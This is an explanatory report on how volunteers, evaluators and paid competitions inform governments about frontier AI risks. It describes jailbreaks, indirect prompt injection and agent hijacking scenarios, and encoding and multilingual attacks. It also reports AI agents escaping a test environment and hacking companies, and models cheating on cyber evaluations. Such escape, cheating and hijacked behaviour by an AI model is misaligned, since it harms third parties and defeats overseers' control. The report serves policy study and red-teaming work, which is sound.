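# How outsiders inform governments about the risks of frontier AI models

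## Why do governments rely on outsiders to understand frontier models?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, called developers, train and release these models, and much of what anyone knows about a new model's dangers starts out inside its developer. A government that wants to know more can question the developer, run tests with its own staff, or draw on outsiders, meaning people who work for neither the state nor the developer. Outsiders include volunteers, academics, people who look for flaws in return for rewards, and staff of organizations that test models as a business or a mission.

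Governments turned to outsiders partly because they had almost no AI experts of their own. In June 2023 the British ministry responsible for AI employed one AI researcher, according to the *Fourth progress report* (2024) of Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. UK AISI was the first safety institute, the general term for a government body that tests advanced AI models or develops ways to test them, whatever its official name. By May 2024 it had more than 30 technical researchers. Safety institutes have grown since then but still use outsiders, so a shortage of staff cannot be the whole explanation.

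### The dangers and the tests

Governments ask most about biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. They worry that a model could give an untrained person practical help with weapons that the person would otherwise lack. A model might also find and exploit software flaws, either for a criminal or on its own as an agent, which is a model that carries out long tasks using software tools. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people running it and evades their attempts to correct or stop it.

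By the end of 2025, the first two risks had been measured well. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models outperformed PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments, and had begun to complete hacking tasks that typically require ten years of experience. Loss of control still seemed confined to the laboratory. The UK government's announcement of those results, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, said that no model had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour in the institute's tests. But in July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had escaped a testing environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official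 says* (Rozen, 2026).

A capability test measures what a model can do when nothing restricts it. Ilott and Leung's *Our First Year* describes the methods UK AISI used in its first twelve months, when it evaluated 16 models. Automated benchmarks put hundreds of questions to a model to assess it quickly. In red teaming, specialists in a threat work through realistic scenarios with the model, deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm so that they can find its weaknesses. In uplift studies, which resemble clinical trials, novices attempt a potentially harmful task with AI, and researchers measure whether the AI improves their performance. All of these results depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability, because a dangerous model can look harmless if they make too little effort.

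In a safeguard test, the tester plays an attacker trying to get past the measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help, such as trained refusals or filters. Testers usually measure the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal under the rules of the test. When UK AISI tested publicly available models this way in April 2024, even basic jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse) worked.

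A reviewer can assess a developer's risk report without using the model, by reading the developer's case that the model is safe enough and checking whether the evidence supports it. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading developers, gives the example of a biological weapons test made up of questions about pathogens. A reviewer might object that such a test measures general knowledge of microbiology and shows little about the ability to make a weapon. But a reviewer working only from documents will miss a bug in the testing software, which rerunning the test would reveal.

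Capability tests and safeguard tests can support different conclusions about the risk of the same model. Suppose a capability test shows that a model can guide a novice through making a toxin, but the model's filters stop every attack in the safeguard test. The developer may decide to release the model anyway, and the reviewer then has to judge whether the attackers tried hard enough for that decision to be reasonable.

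### What governments can do with their own staff

UK AISI has the strongest testing staff of the relevant bodies. It says it has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year, priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing power, and access to leading models before their release. Its researchers do original work as well as routine testing. In July 2026 it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and described early lessons from attacking the internal systems that developers use to monitor their own models. It does not certify models as safe, and it cannot publish all its findings because some are sensitive.

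Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI succeeded the US AI Safety Institute under a plan that NIST presented in June 2025 (NIST, 2025). Its name changed again after President Trump ordered agencies in September 2026 to replace "AI" with "superintelligence" or "SI" (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026). The mandate now appears under the new name in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, though most of the center's published work carries the older one. The center makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators and leads unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security. Its mandate gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples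 of the risks to study but does not mention loss of control.

CAISI's access to models is better than its funding. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, and specialists from across government can take part in the evaluations, in classified settings if necessary. CAISI has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It also has agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which first signed in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

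But the center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. ABC News reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) that in November 2026 it had no permanent head, had stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems performed, and had begun to report informally to a White House office. Critics quoted in the article feared that officials might alter or mute the center's findings to suit the industry, while others thought the closer tie could bring it more prominence and money. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the White House had finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it as of September 10.

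The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act. This gives it legal powers over developers, whereas UK AISI and CAISI depend on developers' consent. The Office can demand information, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates and promotes the country's digital industries, is better known for building testing tools and bringing other people together to use them. It does this partly through public red-teaming exercises, which are open to volunteers from outside the developer, usually at an event or through an open call.

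### The case for outsiders, and the case against

The simplest reason is that a hundred specialists cannot try every language, profession and criminal scheme against every new model. The choice of testers also matters. *Exploring red teaming to identify new and emerging risks* (Hicks, Guest and colleagues, 2023) records the conclusions of a workshop held in September 2023 to advise the British government, run by the research organization RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank. Participants thought a red team works better when it mixes perspectives and includes people who understand the risk, the field and the likely adversary. They also thought red teaming was poor at finding unknown risks and harms that build up slowly. More testers will therefore try a wider range of attacks, but they may still miss some risks.

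Some of the expertise is rare, and the people who have it often work at universities or companies. A third-party evaluator, an organization that tests or reviews a model and belongs neither to its developer nor to a government, can hire them for one project. The data and testing company Scale AI did this for DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that it built with CAISI. Experts chose the questions and PhD-level evaluators reviewed them. Scale then ran about 30 frontier models through the test, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Models typically got about half the questions right, and the best got about 67%. Models that recognized a question as potentially dangerous still answered it in most cases. CAISI thus learned about the models' safeguards as well as their chemistry knowledge without having to assemble the team itself.

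Outsiders tend to argue that governments need them because they are independent. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, argue that commercial priorities and habits of thought constrain a company's tests of its own product, and that outsiders bring different methods as well as different interests. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, largely agrees, acknowledging that outside testers who repeat a developer's evaluation often discover coding errors, biased scoring or results that shift with small changes in wording. This admission carries more weight than the same claim from evaluators, who stand to gain work from it. Independence from the government also matters, because if a state body stops publishing, an outsider who publishes may be the only check on what officials choose to say.

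Outsiders can also work quickly, because anyone can start testing a public model on the day it comes out, without negotiating an agreement. Speed matters because abilities spread to models that anyone can download. UK AISI estimated in 2026 that the best of these open-weight models performed on cyber tasks like closed models released four to seven months earlier. A warning about a closed model is much less useful if it takes longer than that to arrive. But outsiders lose this advantage once they work through official channels. Scale and the US center announced their partnership in February 2025, and its first benchmark, DualChem, appeared twenty months later.

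However, outsiders know less about a model than its developer, whose staff have the training records, the internal versions of the model and the logs of what it did. An outsider typing questions into the public version of a model would have had little chance of discovering that another version had broken out of a test environment. The public learned of the July 2026 break-ins because the companies disclosed them. The Frontier Model Forum therefore wants outside assessment to complement internal work and never to replace it, though developers could be expected to take that position anyway.

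Governments, for their part, have the advantage of access to secrets. Intelligence agencies may know which weapons a hostile group is trying to make and where it is stuck. Without that knowledge, a tester can establish that a model gives good chemistry advice, but not whether the advice solves a problem that any real attacker has. Outsiders with security clearance can help, but there are few of them.

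Using outsiders also creates risks. Tlaie and Farrell, who want evaluators to have deeper access to models, acknowledge that remote testing exposes developers to model theft and tampering. Few organizations are qualified, and their results are hard to compare without common technical standards. Tlaie and Farrell answer that waiting for a mature profession would let weak practices become entrenched, and that governments could begin with the most capable models. This seems right but incomplete. Outsiders are most useful for attacking safeguards and checking arguments that a developer has an interest in believing, and much less useful for assessing events that only the developer can see or threats that only an intelligence service understands.

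### Where a finding goes

Whether an outsider's findings reach a government depends a good deal on who commissioned the work. The client usually chooses the question, sets the terms of access and decides who may read the findings.

A commissioned evaluator is a third party that evaluates models for a government under a contract, grant or formal agreement. For DualChem, for example, the government chose chemistry, Scale built the test, and the questions were kept private so that models could not be trained on them. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the analysis and policy decisions had to be the government's, but that Scale could build such tests in any field officials cared about. Scale has an obvious interest in getting this work. Outsiders can also influence how governments test models without reporting a discovery. NIST, for example, is taking public comments until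 February 22, 2027 on a draft guide to measuring uplift.

When the client is the developer, the outsider may be responding to a bug bounty, a standing or time-limited offer to pay for flaw reports that meet published rules. At the other extreme, an embedded evaluator is a third-party evaluator whose staff work inside the developer with access to internal systems. In both cases the developer learns of the findings first, and what the government learns depends on the contract, the developer's goodwill and legal requirements. An outsider with no client can study anything and tell anyone, but usually has only black-box access, meaning access to a model's inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, and white-box access includes the model's weights and inner workings.

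A chemist might find that a newly released model refuses to help make a toxic compound when asked plainly, but gives correct advice when the same request is written like a factory checklist.

If the chemist works for a commissioned evaluator, the discovery can reach an official within days but may go no further. The contract may cover only cyberattacks, leaving nobody at the institute responsible for following up a chemistry result. The developer may update the model before the institute can reproduce the effect. If the institute does confirm it, secrecy may keep the details from other ministries and allied governments, and an institute without legal powers can ask but not order the developer to fix the problem.

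If the chemist sends the report to the developer, the weakness may be fixed soonest, but this is also where the government can most easily lose track of it. A junior reviewer may reject the report because it falls outside the bounty's rules. An engineer may block the checklist wording without fixing the underlying weakness. A confidentiality agreement may forbid the chemist to tell anyone else. Months later, an official may read in the developer's risk report that external testers found some weaknesses and the company fixed them, but have no way to tell how serious they were. A duty to report incidents might not help, because a weakness that has not yet hurt anybody may not qualify as a reportable incident. At a workshop in May 2026, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguished formal notices to an authority about qualifying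 incidents from the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among companies, researchers and governments.

Publishing avoids both gatekeepers, but the chemist may keep the discovery secret for fear of losing the account or being sued. A safe harbor is meant to remove that fear. It is a promise, made by a company or written into law, not to punish good-faith research that follows stated rules. A chemist who does publish has to choose how much to reveal. Criminals can use the exact wording if it is published, but officials, who have many such claims to read, may need it to tell a real weakness from an exaggerated one.

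The chemist can also combine the routes by sending the details privately to the developer and the safety institute, then publishing a summary once the flaw is fixed. This is a form of flaw disclosure, which means reporting a weakness to those who can fix it or are affected by it, before or instead of making it public. The chemist then doesn't depend on a single recipient, provided that the chemist knows whom to write to and somebody at the institute has time to repeat the test. Even then, the government may gain only a useful confirmation if its own red team has already found the checklist trick.

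## What have public red-teaming exercises told governments?

A public red-teaming exercise is the easiest way for an outsider to test a model while officials watch. Volunteers need no contract, and a government that helps organize the event can influence what they test. The US and Singaporean governments have taken part in several large exercises since 2023. They have learned a lot about false answers, bias and leaked data, but very little about weapons, cyberattacks by AI or loss of control.

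### DEF CON, August 2023

The first large exercise took place at DEF CON, an annual hackers' convention in Las Vegas. AI Village, a community that runs AI events at the convention, organized it with two nonprofits, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence. The White House announced the event in May 2023, when President Biden and Vice President Harris met leading AI companies. Its science office then helped design the tasks, as Alan Mislove, an official there, wrote in August. The White House's influence over the companies probably mattered more than its technical advice. According to CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT*, it took White House involvement to persuade them to take part.

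Participants had 50 minutes to attempt any of 21 tasks, such as extracting a hidden credit card number, getting a model to invent a law, or persuading it to excuse human rights abuses. The organizers supplied eight models, from developers including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, without revealing which was which. Participants who thought an attack had worked submitted the conversation to a panel of judges for grading. The panel had seven members, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*.

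The judges sometimes disagreed. One task was to make a model say that one group of people was less valuable than another, and a participant got a model to rank doctors above other professions. Some judges thought the model had only described the profession's value to society. Rumman Chowdhury, a judge and the head of Humane Intelligence, thought it had ranked people, because chance alone does not decide who becomes a doctor.

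The organizers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, show that 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations with the models and submitted 6,384 of them, of which the judges accepted 2,702. The slides give the acceptance rate as 45.39%, but the counts give 42.3%. Neither number is an attack success rate, because people submitted only the conversations they believed had succeeded. About 15% of all conversations ended in an accepted submission.

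The organizers published their analysis in April 2024, almost eight months after the event. Judges accepted 76% of submissions meant to show a model making a mathematical error and 61% of those meant to show it inventing a place, but only 20% of those meant to show it excusing human rights violations, according to ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses*. Telling a model to ignore its earlier instructions, a well-known trick, failed in all 580 attempts. Asking a question that contained a false assumption worked much better. One participant asked how Qatar being the biggest iron producer affected the world economy, and the model described Qatar's iron reserves, although Qatar is not a significant producer. Chowdhury concluded that companies and regulators should worry less about elaborate tricks and more about chatbots that confirm what users already believe.

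That advice was useful to an official drafting guidance on misinformation, but the published results did not reveal which company's model was weakest. The data did not identify the developers, and Sven Cattell, the founder of AI Village, said the organizers' agreements with the companies were more constraining than he would have liked. Some companies had supplied research models with little safety training, while others had supplied models surrounded by extra filters, according to a passage from the organizers' report reproduced in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). An average across these systems does not describe any product the public was using. Some of the people who wrote the organizers' report worked for Google and Cohere, whose models were under test. They maintained that their analysis was independent, but they let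 the corporate, government and civil society partners review the report before publication.

In October 2023, five months before the organizers published their analysis, President Biden ordered developers of the most advanced systems to red team them and report the results to the government. The analysis therefore cannot have shaped the order. At most, the event had shown officials that companies would let strangers attack their models in public. Mislove made a similar point in an early assessment, writing that the event had helped to create a norm of continuous external red teaming and could serve as a prototype.

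AI Village redesigned the exercise for DEF CON 2024. The White House was no longer a partner, and *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes only one government contribution, UK AISI's free testing software Inspect, which all the participants used. Participants attacked a single model and compared its behavior with its model card, the document in which a developer explains what a model is supposed to do. They now had to show that their prompts were statistically likely to produce bad answers, not just that they had produced one. This made the reports more reliable, but the target was an open model less advanced than GPT-4, according to CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* by Colin Shea-Blymyer, who won the prize for the best single submission. A government could learn from the event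 how to collect flaw reports, but not much about frontier models.

### The ARIA pilot: spoilers in place of secrets

In September and October 2024, NIST used volunteers in its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) program. Humane Intelligence ran the public part online, and any US resident aged 18 or over could enroll. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025), the organizers' account, puts enrollment at 457 and the number of models at three. NIST counted seven applications (products built on models) from five organizations, according to the abstract of its report by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues.

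The volunteers tried to make a meal planner suggest food that would harm the user or break the user's diet, a travel adviser invent places or routes, and a television guide reveal how a series ends. NIST chose each task to represent something more serious. In its instructions, it told the volunteers that plot spoilers stood in for private, proprietary and dangerous information. The program's lead said in an interview with AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, that they also represented classified information.

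With the substitution, NIST could invite hundreds of strangers to extract the secret, and publish their methods, without any risk that someone would learn to make a poison. The task also has the same structure as a real safeguard, because the application must withhold information from one user while still answering that user's other questions.

The spoiler task differs from a real test of weapons safeguards in two ways. Developers build safeguards against requests for help with weapons, but have little reason to protect the last episode of *Friends*. A model may therefore reveal a plot twist but still refuse to give a dangerous recipe. It may also keep the plot secret but help a chemist who knows how to divide a recipe into innocent-looking questions. The task also doesn't test whether the information would work, which is the question that most concerns a safety institute. Anyone can check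 a spoiler by watching the program, but checking instructions for a pathogen takes an expert and sometimes a laboratory.

NIST (2025) reported on the pilot in November, about a year after the volunteers had finished. Besides red teaming, NIST had run a fixed list of prompts through the applications and asked ordinary users to try the applications for everyday purposes. Annotators then read 508 of the resulting conversations. In NIST's calibrated figures, they found 49 violations of the applications' rules and 218 cases without one, a violation rate of about 18%. These figures cover all three kinds of testing, so 18% is not the success rate of the attacks. NIST also counted withholding permitted information as a violation, so some of the 49 may be cases of excessive caution.

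Even with such simple subjects, the annotators could not tell whether an application had broken a rule in about 15% of the judgments where they faced the question (111 of 741 in the uncalibrated data). A government that plans to have crowds test for subtler harms should expect annotators to be unsure more often.

The most informative result was that an application's risk score depended on how it was tested. NIST scored applications from 0 to 10, with higher scores for greater risk. The travel adviser scored 0.72 on the fixed prompts but 2.88 under red teaming, so a test that used only prepared questions would have made it look safer than it was. The meal planner scored higher on the fixed prompts (6.30) than under red teaming (3.39), and the television guide scored highest in tests with ordinary users. NIST warned against comparing the applications with one another, since each had a different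 task, but the differences between test methods within each application are a good reason to use more than one kind of test.

NIST used the pilot to develop its methods. In September 2026 it published a manual for planning ARIA-style evaluations, according to NIST's *Search Publications by* page for one of the manual's authors. Outsiders had thus helped a government body learn how to measure AI applications in use, but had told it nothing about severe risks that its own staff could not have discovered by other means.

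### CAMLIS: the report that never came out

A harder exercise followed ARIA, and its organizers drew their red teamers from ARIA's 30 highest scorers. It took place in Arlington, Virginia, on October 24–26, 2024, during the Conference on Applied Machine Learning in Information Security (CAMLIS). Four owners had applied to have their systems attacked. The systems were office software that used generative AI for tasks such as making video and answering questions about a collection of documents.

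Kennedy and colleagues describe Humane Intelligence's partner only as an undisclosed part of the US government. In *Red Teaming 2*, one red teamer recalls talking at the event with staff from NIST, the White House science office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), as well as engineers from Microsoft and Meta. So officials heard about at least some of the work directly.

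The red teamers, divided into two teams, tried to make the systems misbehave in six categories of risk and also judged whether those categories were useful. The categories came from the publication NIST AI 600-1, which lists the risks of generative AI and suggests ways to reduce them. Companies and agencies use such lists to decide what to test, but a category that seems sensible on paper may be too vague for a tester deciding whether a particular video falls under it. NIST could hardly have learned this from the people who wrote the categories, because they already knew what they meant. Testing the categories may therefore have been more useful to the government than the attacks.

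WIRED reported in August 2025 that the red teamers had found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave. That figure doesn't show how often each method worked or how much harm it could do.

The red teamers' report was never published. One of them confirmed this in *unofficial publication* (2025), a blog post that describes the report as a record of the vulnerabilities and the methods used to exploit them. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, people familiar with the matter told WIRED that the government withheld the report to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that releasing such studies had already been very difficult under President Biden. NIST and its parent, the Department of Commerce, declined to comment. The blog post invites readers to draw their own conclusions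 from the date, January 2025, but adds no evidence about the motive. The political explanation is plausible but rests on unnamed sources.

Officials at the event learned from it directly, but withholding the report kept the findings from everyone else who could have used them, including foreign safety institutes, other agencies and companies relying on NIST's framework. The organizers' later paper explains the design of the exercise but does not list the methods or give the verdict on the framework.

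In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for NIST to revise its risk management framework to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity, equity and inclusion. A field test of a related NIST document would have been relevant to that revision, so the timing made the loss worse. The same plan called for more red teaming, including a hackathon in which people from American universities would test AI systems for security flaws and other weaknesses.

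The Pentagon has also used crowds to test models, but drew them mostly from its own staff. In January 2025 it announced the results of a pilot in which more than 200 clinicians and health analysts from the military health system tested three language models on summarizing clinical notes and answering medical questions. They reported more than 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases, which the Pentagon planned to use to build tests for future products. Humane Intelligence, an outside organization, supplied the method and ran the exercise.

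### Singapore and the languages that developers neglect

Singapore's IMDA used outsiders because neither its own staff nor most developers could judge what counts as an offensive stereotype across Hindi, Thai and Korean. In November 2024, IMDA and Humane Intelligence brought 54 specialists in linguistics, sociology and cultural studies from nine Asian countries to Singapore. In earlier workshops, the specialists had chosen the kinds of bias that mattered most in each country, such as caste in India and physical appearance in South Korea.

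Specialists at the in-person exercise tested four models: Claude 3.5 from Anthropic, Llama 3.1 from Meta, Aya from Cohere, and SEA-LION, which the national program AI Singapore had adapted to Southeast Asian languages. IMDA asked them to behave like ordinary users instead of attackers. They flagged 2,209 answers, and trained annotators accepted 1,335, or about 60%, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025). In December another 308 people took part online and flagged 3,104 answers, of which annotators accepted 1,887, also about 60%. The specialists averaged about 25 accepted answers each, compared with six for each online participant over twelve days.

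Questions that sounded complimentary worked particularly well. Models that might have refused to name the ugliest people in South Korea would say which province had the prettiest. About 69% of the accepted examples from the in-person exercise were in regional languages and 31% in English. IMDA took this as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English, but acknowledged that the testers' command of the languages had affected the result. The split is weak evidence at best, because it doesn't show how often attempts in each language succeeded.

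IMDA also reported that 86% of the accepted examples had needed only one prompt. However, IMDA had deliberately rewarded single prompts in its scoring because they are easier to turn into automated tests, and this encouraged participants to submit them. Regulators therefore cannot use the figure to estimate how often ordinary users run into bias after one question.

IMDA's decision to reward single prompts shows that it had planned how to use the data before collecting any. It found human testing and annotation too laborious to repeat on a large scale, so it set out to convert the examples into benchmarks that could test later models for cultural bias. It also published the method so that other countries could copy it, and reported that IndiaAI, the Indian government's AI program, was considering a similar exercise. No American exercise had led so directly from volunteers' work to a tool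 a government could reuse.

IMDA held a second exercise in January 2026, this time on leaks of confidential data. After a training session on the basics, more than 80 testers from 14 countries attacked seven simulated applications. Each application contained a hidden piece of text, different for each tester, and an attack succeeded only if the tester obtained that text. This avoided disputes like the one the judges had at DEF CON over the value of doctors. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) gives true attack success rates, calculated by dividing successes by all attempts.

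| Kind of attack | Success in English | Success in regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the purpose of a request in the nuances of a language | 48% | 59% |
| Using unusual spelling or encoding | 22% | 53% |
| Appealing to authority or social custom | 38% | 26% |
| Presenting the request as part of another task | 46% | 47% |

Unusual spelling or encoding fooled the applications much more easily in regional languages than in English. One tester got the secret out of an application on the first attempt in Khmer, the language of Cambodia, but needed 58 attempts in English. Appeals to authority, however, worked better in English, and the last kind of attack worked almost equally well in both. GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026) therefore goes too far in claiming that the applications were far more secure in English. An institute could still conclude that it should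 repeat its own safeguard tests in several languages, especially tests that involve altered text.

Other governments could learn this at first hand, because Japan's AI Safety Institute was a partner in the 2026 exercise and the French and South Korean institutes sent observers, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026). However, the applications ran on two mid-sized open models, one from Google and one from AI Singapore, each with 27 billion parameters. Both were much weaker than the frontier models of January 2026, so the success rates do not carry over to frontier models. IMDA had moved its attention from models to applications because that is where citizens have most contact with AI, as one of its officials told GovInsider. This is a sensible priority for a regulator of digital services, but it differs from that of a safety institute, which is concerned with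 the most capable models.

### The charge of theater

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, by Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, describes presenting red teaming as an answer to every risk of AI as security theater, meaning protection that looks impressive but makes nobody safer. Hoda Heidari, who co-wrote the paper, argued at a Carnegie Mellon event meant to help NIST write its red-teaming guidelines that nobody had settled what a red-teaming exercise must include, how to run one well, or what part it should play in regulation (Carnegie Mellon University, *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, 2024).

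This criticism covers companies' private red teaming as well as public events, and DEF CON 2023 was vulnerable to it in some respects. The event had a White House sponsor, a visit from the president's science adviser and thousands of people in line, but the resulting report could not name the model that had failed. ARIA and the 2026 exercise in Singapore were less vulnerable because they had little glamour and clearer rules, so critics would have to object to what they measured rather than how they looked.

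Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 people and observed three public events for *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, a study by the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance. They found that the public can test only finished systems and has no say while a company is building them. They also note that red teams in the military and in cybersecurity examine an organization's people and procedures, whereas red teamers of generative AI mostly type prompts. One practitioner told them that the job had been to tell the client it needed a risk assessment, not to attack models. Volunteers who find that a chatbot gives away credit card numbers can't learn from prompting it who at the company knew about the problem and approved the release.

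Singh and colleagues nevertheless see value in the events as public education, because participants learn how the systems fail. This benefits the participants more than the government.

For a safety institute, the most serious shortcoming of these exercises is that they leave out expert-level dangers. None of the tasks at DEF CON in 2023, in ARIA or in Singapore was devoted to biological or chemical weapons, or to an AI system escaping control. The 2026 Singapore exercise did involve hacking, but participants hacked AI applications, so it did not test whether an AI could hack a bank. Organizers have good reason to avoid such subjects. If a volunteer extracted instructions for a weapon, that would itself be dangerous, and most volunteers could not judge whether the instructions were correct. Failure by a thousand amateurs would not be reassuring either, since one trained biologist might succeed.

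Kennedy and colleagues write that red teaming is no silver bullet, and *What an Effort to Hack Chatbots Says About AI Safety* (2024) reports that Humane Intelligence's researchers said much the same about DEF CON. They defend public exercises on the ground that a developer's own team is too uniform and tends to look for harms the developer has already defined. People from across a country or region bring other languages and other ideas of what counts as harm. Smaller companies that cannot afford red teams also get their products tested. Kennedy and colleagues are assessing events that several of them organized, and one of them works for IMDA. But Michael Sellitto, a policy official at Anthropic, lent their case some support at DEF CON, where he told CyberScoop that a company cannot red team at that scale by itself.

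The evidence from Singapore supports the organizers on language and culture. A government would have had difficulty learning what the specialists found in nine countries any other way. On severe risks, the evidence is thinner and comes mainly from how CAMLIS chose its red teamers. The open contest in ARIA worked as a talent search. One of the people it brought to Arlington, a scholar with a doctorate in the humanities who wrote *Red Teaming 2*, turned out to be good at breaking models with ordinary language. A safety institute would probably not have recruited such a person from a résumé. An institute could use the same method to find people who are unusually good at getting past refusals, then have them work on dangerous subjects in private, beside a biologist or chemist who can tell whether the answers are right.

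## What do prize competitions and bug bounties reveal?

Volunteers at public red-teaming exercises receive little or nothing for a successful attack. Payment changes what people look for. If every success earns a few dollars, it makes sense to find an attack that works and repeat it on as many models as possible. If the only reward is $25,000 for one extraordinary result, a skilled person may spend weeks on it and find nothing. Organizers can also pay outsiders to write tests instead of attacking models. Paid work has covered some subjects that volunteer events avoided, including biological weapons, but whoever pays usually also decides whether a government sees the results.

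### Paying for every successful attack

In March and April 2025, UK AISI funded and judged an open competition to attack AI agents. Gray Swan, an AI security company that sells services to developers, ran it online for a month. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others added to the prize pool, which came to $171,800. Participants attacked 22 models from eight developers, and some of the models were not yet public. Gray Swan hid the models' names, and participants who tried to identify a model risked disqualification.

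*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by staff of Gray Swan and UK AISI, describes 44 scenarios in which participants tried to make an AI agent break a particular rule. Each agent had a job, some simulated tools and a set of rules. One scenario involved a medical assistant and another patient's records. In another, the organizers told a shopping agent that its user was 14, and participants tried to get it to buy a gun. Participants could talk to the agent directly or plant instructions in material it would read, such as a web page. Security researchers call the second method indirect prompt injection or agent hijacking.

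An AI judge ruled on each submission immediately, and participants who disagreed could appeal to a person. According to Gray Swan (2025), UK AISI helped calibrate the AI judge and reviewed all the appeals. The US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, joined as co-judge, but Gray Swan (2025) announced this only on April 2, four days before the competition ended. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded. That was too many attempts for a panel of human judges like the one at DEF CON.

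Participants successfully attacked every model in every scenario. Across all attempts, the attack success rate ranged from 1.47% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning to 6.49% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. OpenAI's GPT-4o, the best model not made by Anthropic, had a rate of 2.41%. Seven of the 22 models are anonymous in the published ranking at their developers' request, so the public still cannot tell how some products did.

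*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that indirect attacks, which use planted instructions, succeeded far more often than direct attacks made through conversation. The average success rates were 27.1% for indirect attacks and 5.7% for direct ones, and for forbidden actions they were 36.8% and 4.2%. These averages must be calculated on a different base from the rates for each model, because only about 3.4% of all attempts succeeded. The gap is still large enough to matter to an agency deciding whether to let an agent read its incoming mail.

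The prize rules, set out in Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, strongly influenced what people looked for. Half the money went to those who broke the most combinations of model and scenario. Another $45,000 went into pools shared by all successful attackers, so each success was worth less as others found more. Participants could score only once for each combination, which made it more profitable to adapt a working attack to another model than to study one model closely. The five leaders each finished with 924 successes, and speed decided their order. They had probably run out of combinations that counted, and if so, the leaderboard gave them no reason to look for subtler weaknesses.

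Gray Swan also set aside $10,000 for examples of models refusing harmless requests. Without such a prize, a model that refuses nearly everything can look like the best one.

The prize money came to less than $3 per successful attack, not counting staff and computing costs. The organizers made a benchmark from 4,700 of the attacks and tested 19 models on it, including two that had not been in the competition. One attempt per scenario made the models break their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, and with 10 to 100 attempts most models failed in nearly all of them. The organizers planned to keep the leaderboard private and update it through later competitions. Like the organizers of ARIA, UK AISI gained a source of recruits, since the ten highest scorers could get fast-tracked job interviews there or at Gray Swan.

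### What CAISI learned from a second competition

Gray Swan later ran a smaller competition on indirect attacks, sponsored by UK AISI and several developers, with $40,000 in prizes. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and gave its user no sign of it. For example, an email assistant might mark an urgent message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) counted 271,588 attempts by 464 people, of which 8,648 succeeded. A program checked what the agent had done, and an AI judge scored its final answer.

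The success rates of attacks on the 13 models ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios that counted and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of them. More capable models tended to be slightly harder to break, but the relationship was weak enough that it could be due to chance.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* concludes from these differences that such comparisons can help users judge the risks of models they might adopt. An agency buying software for its staff cannot assume that the most capable model is also the safest one to use with untrusted documents.

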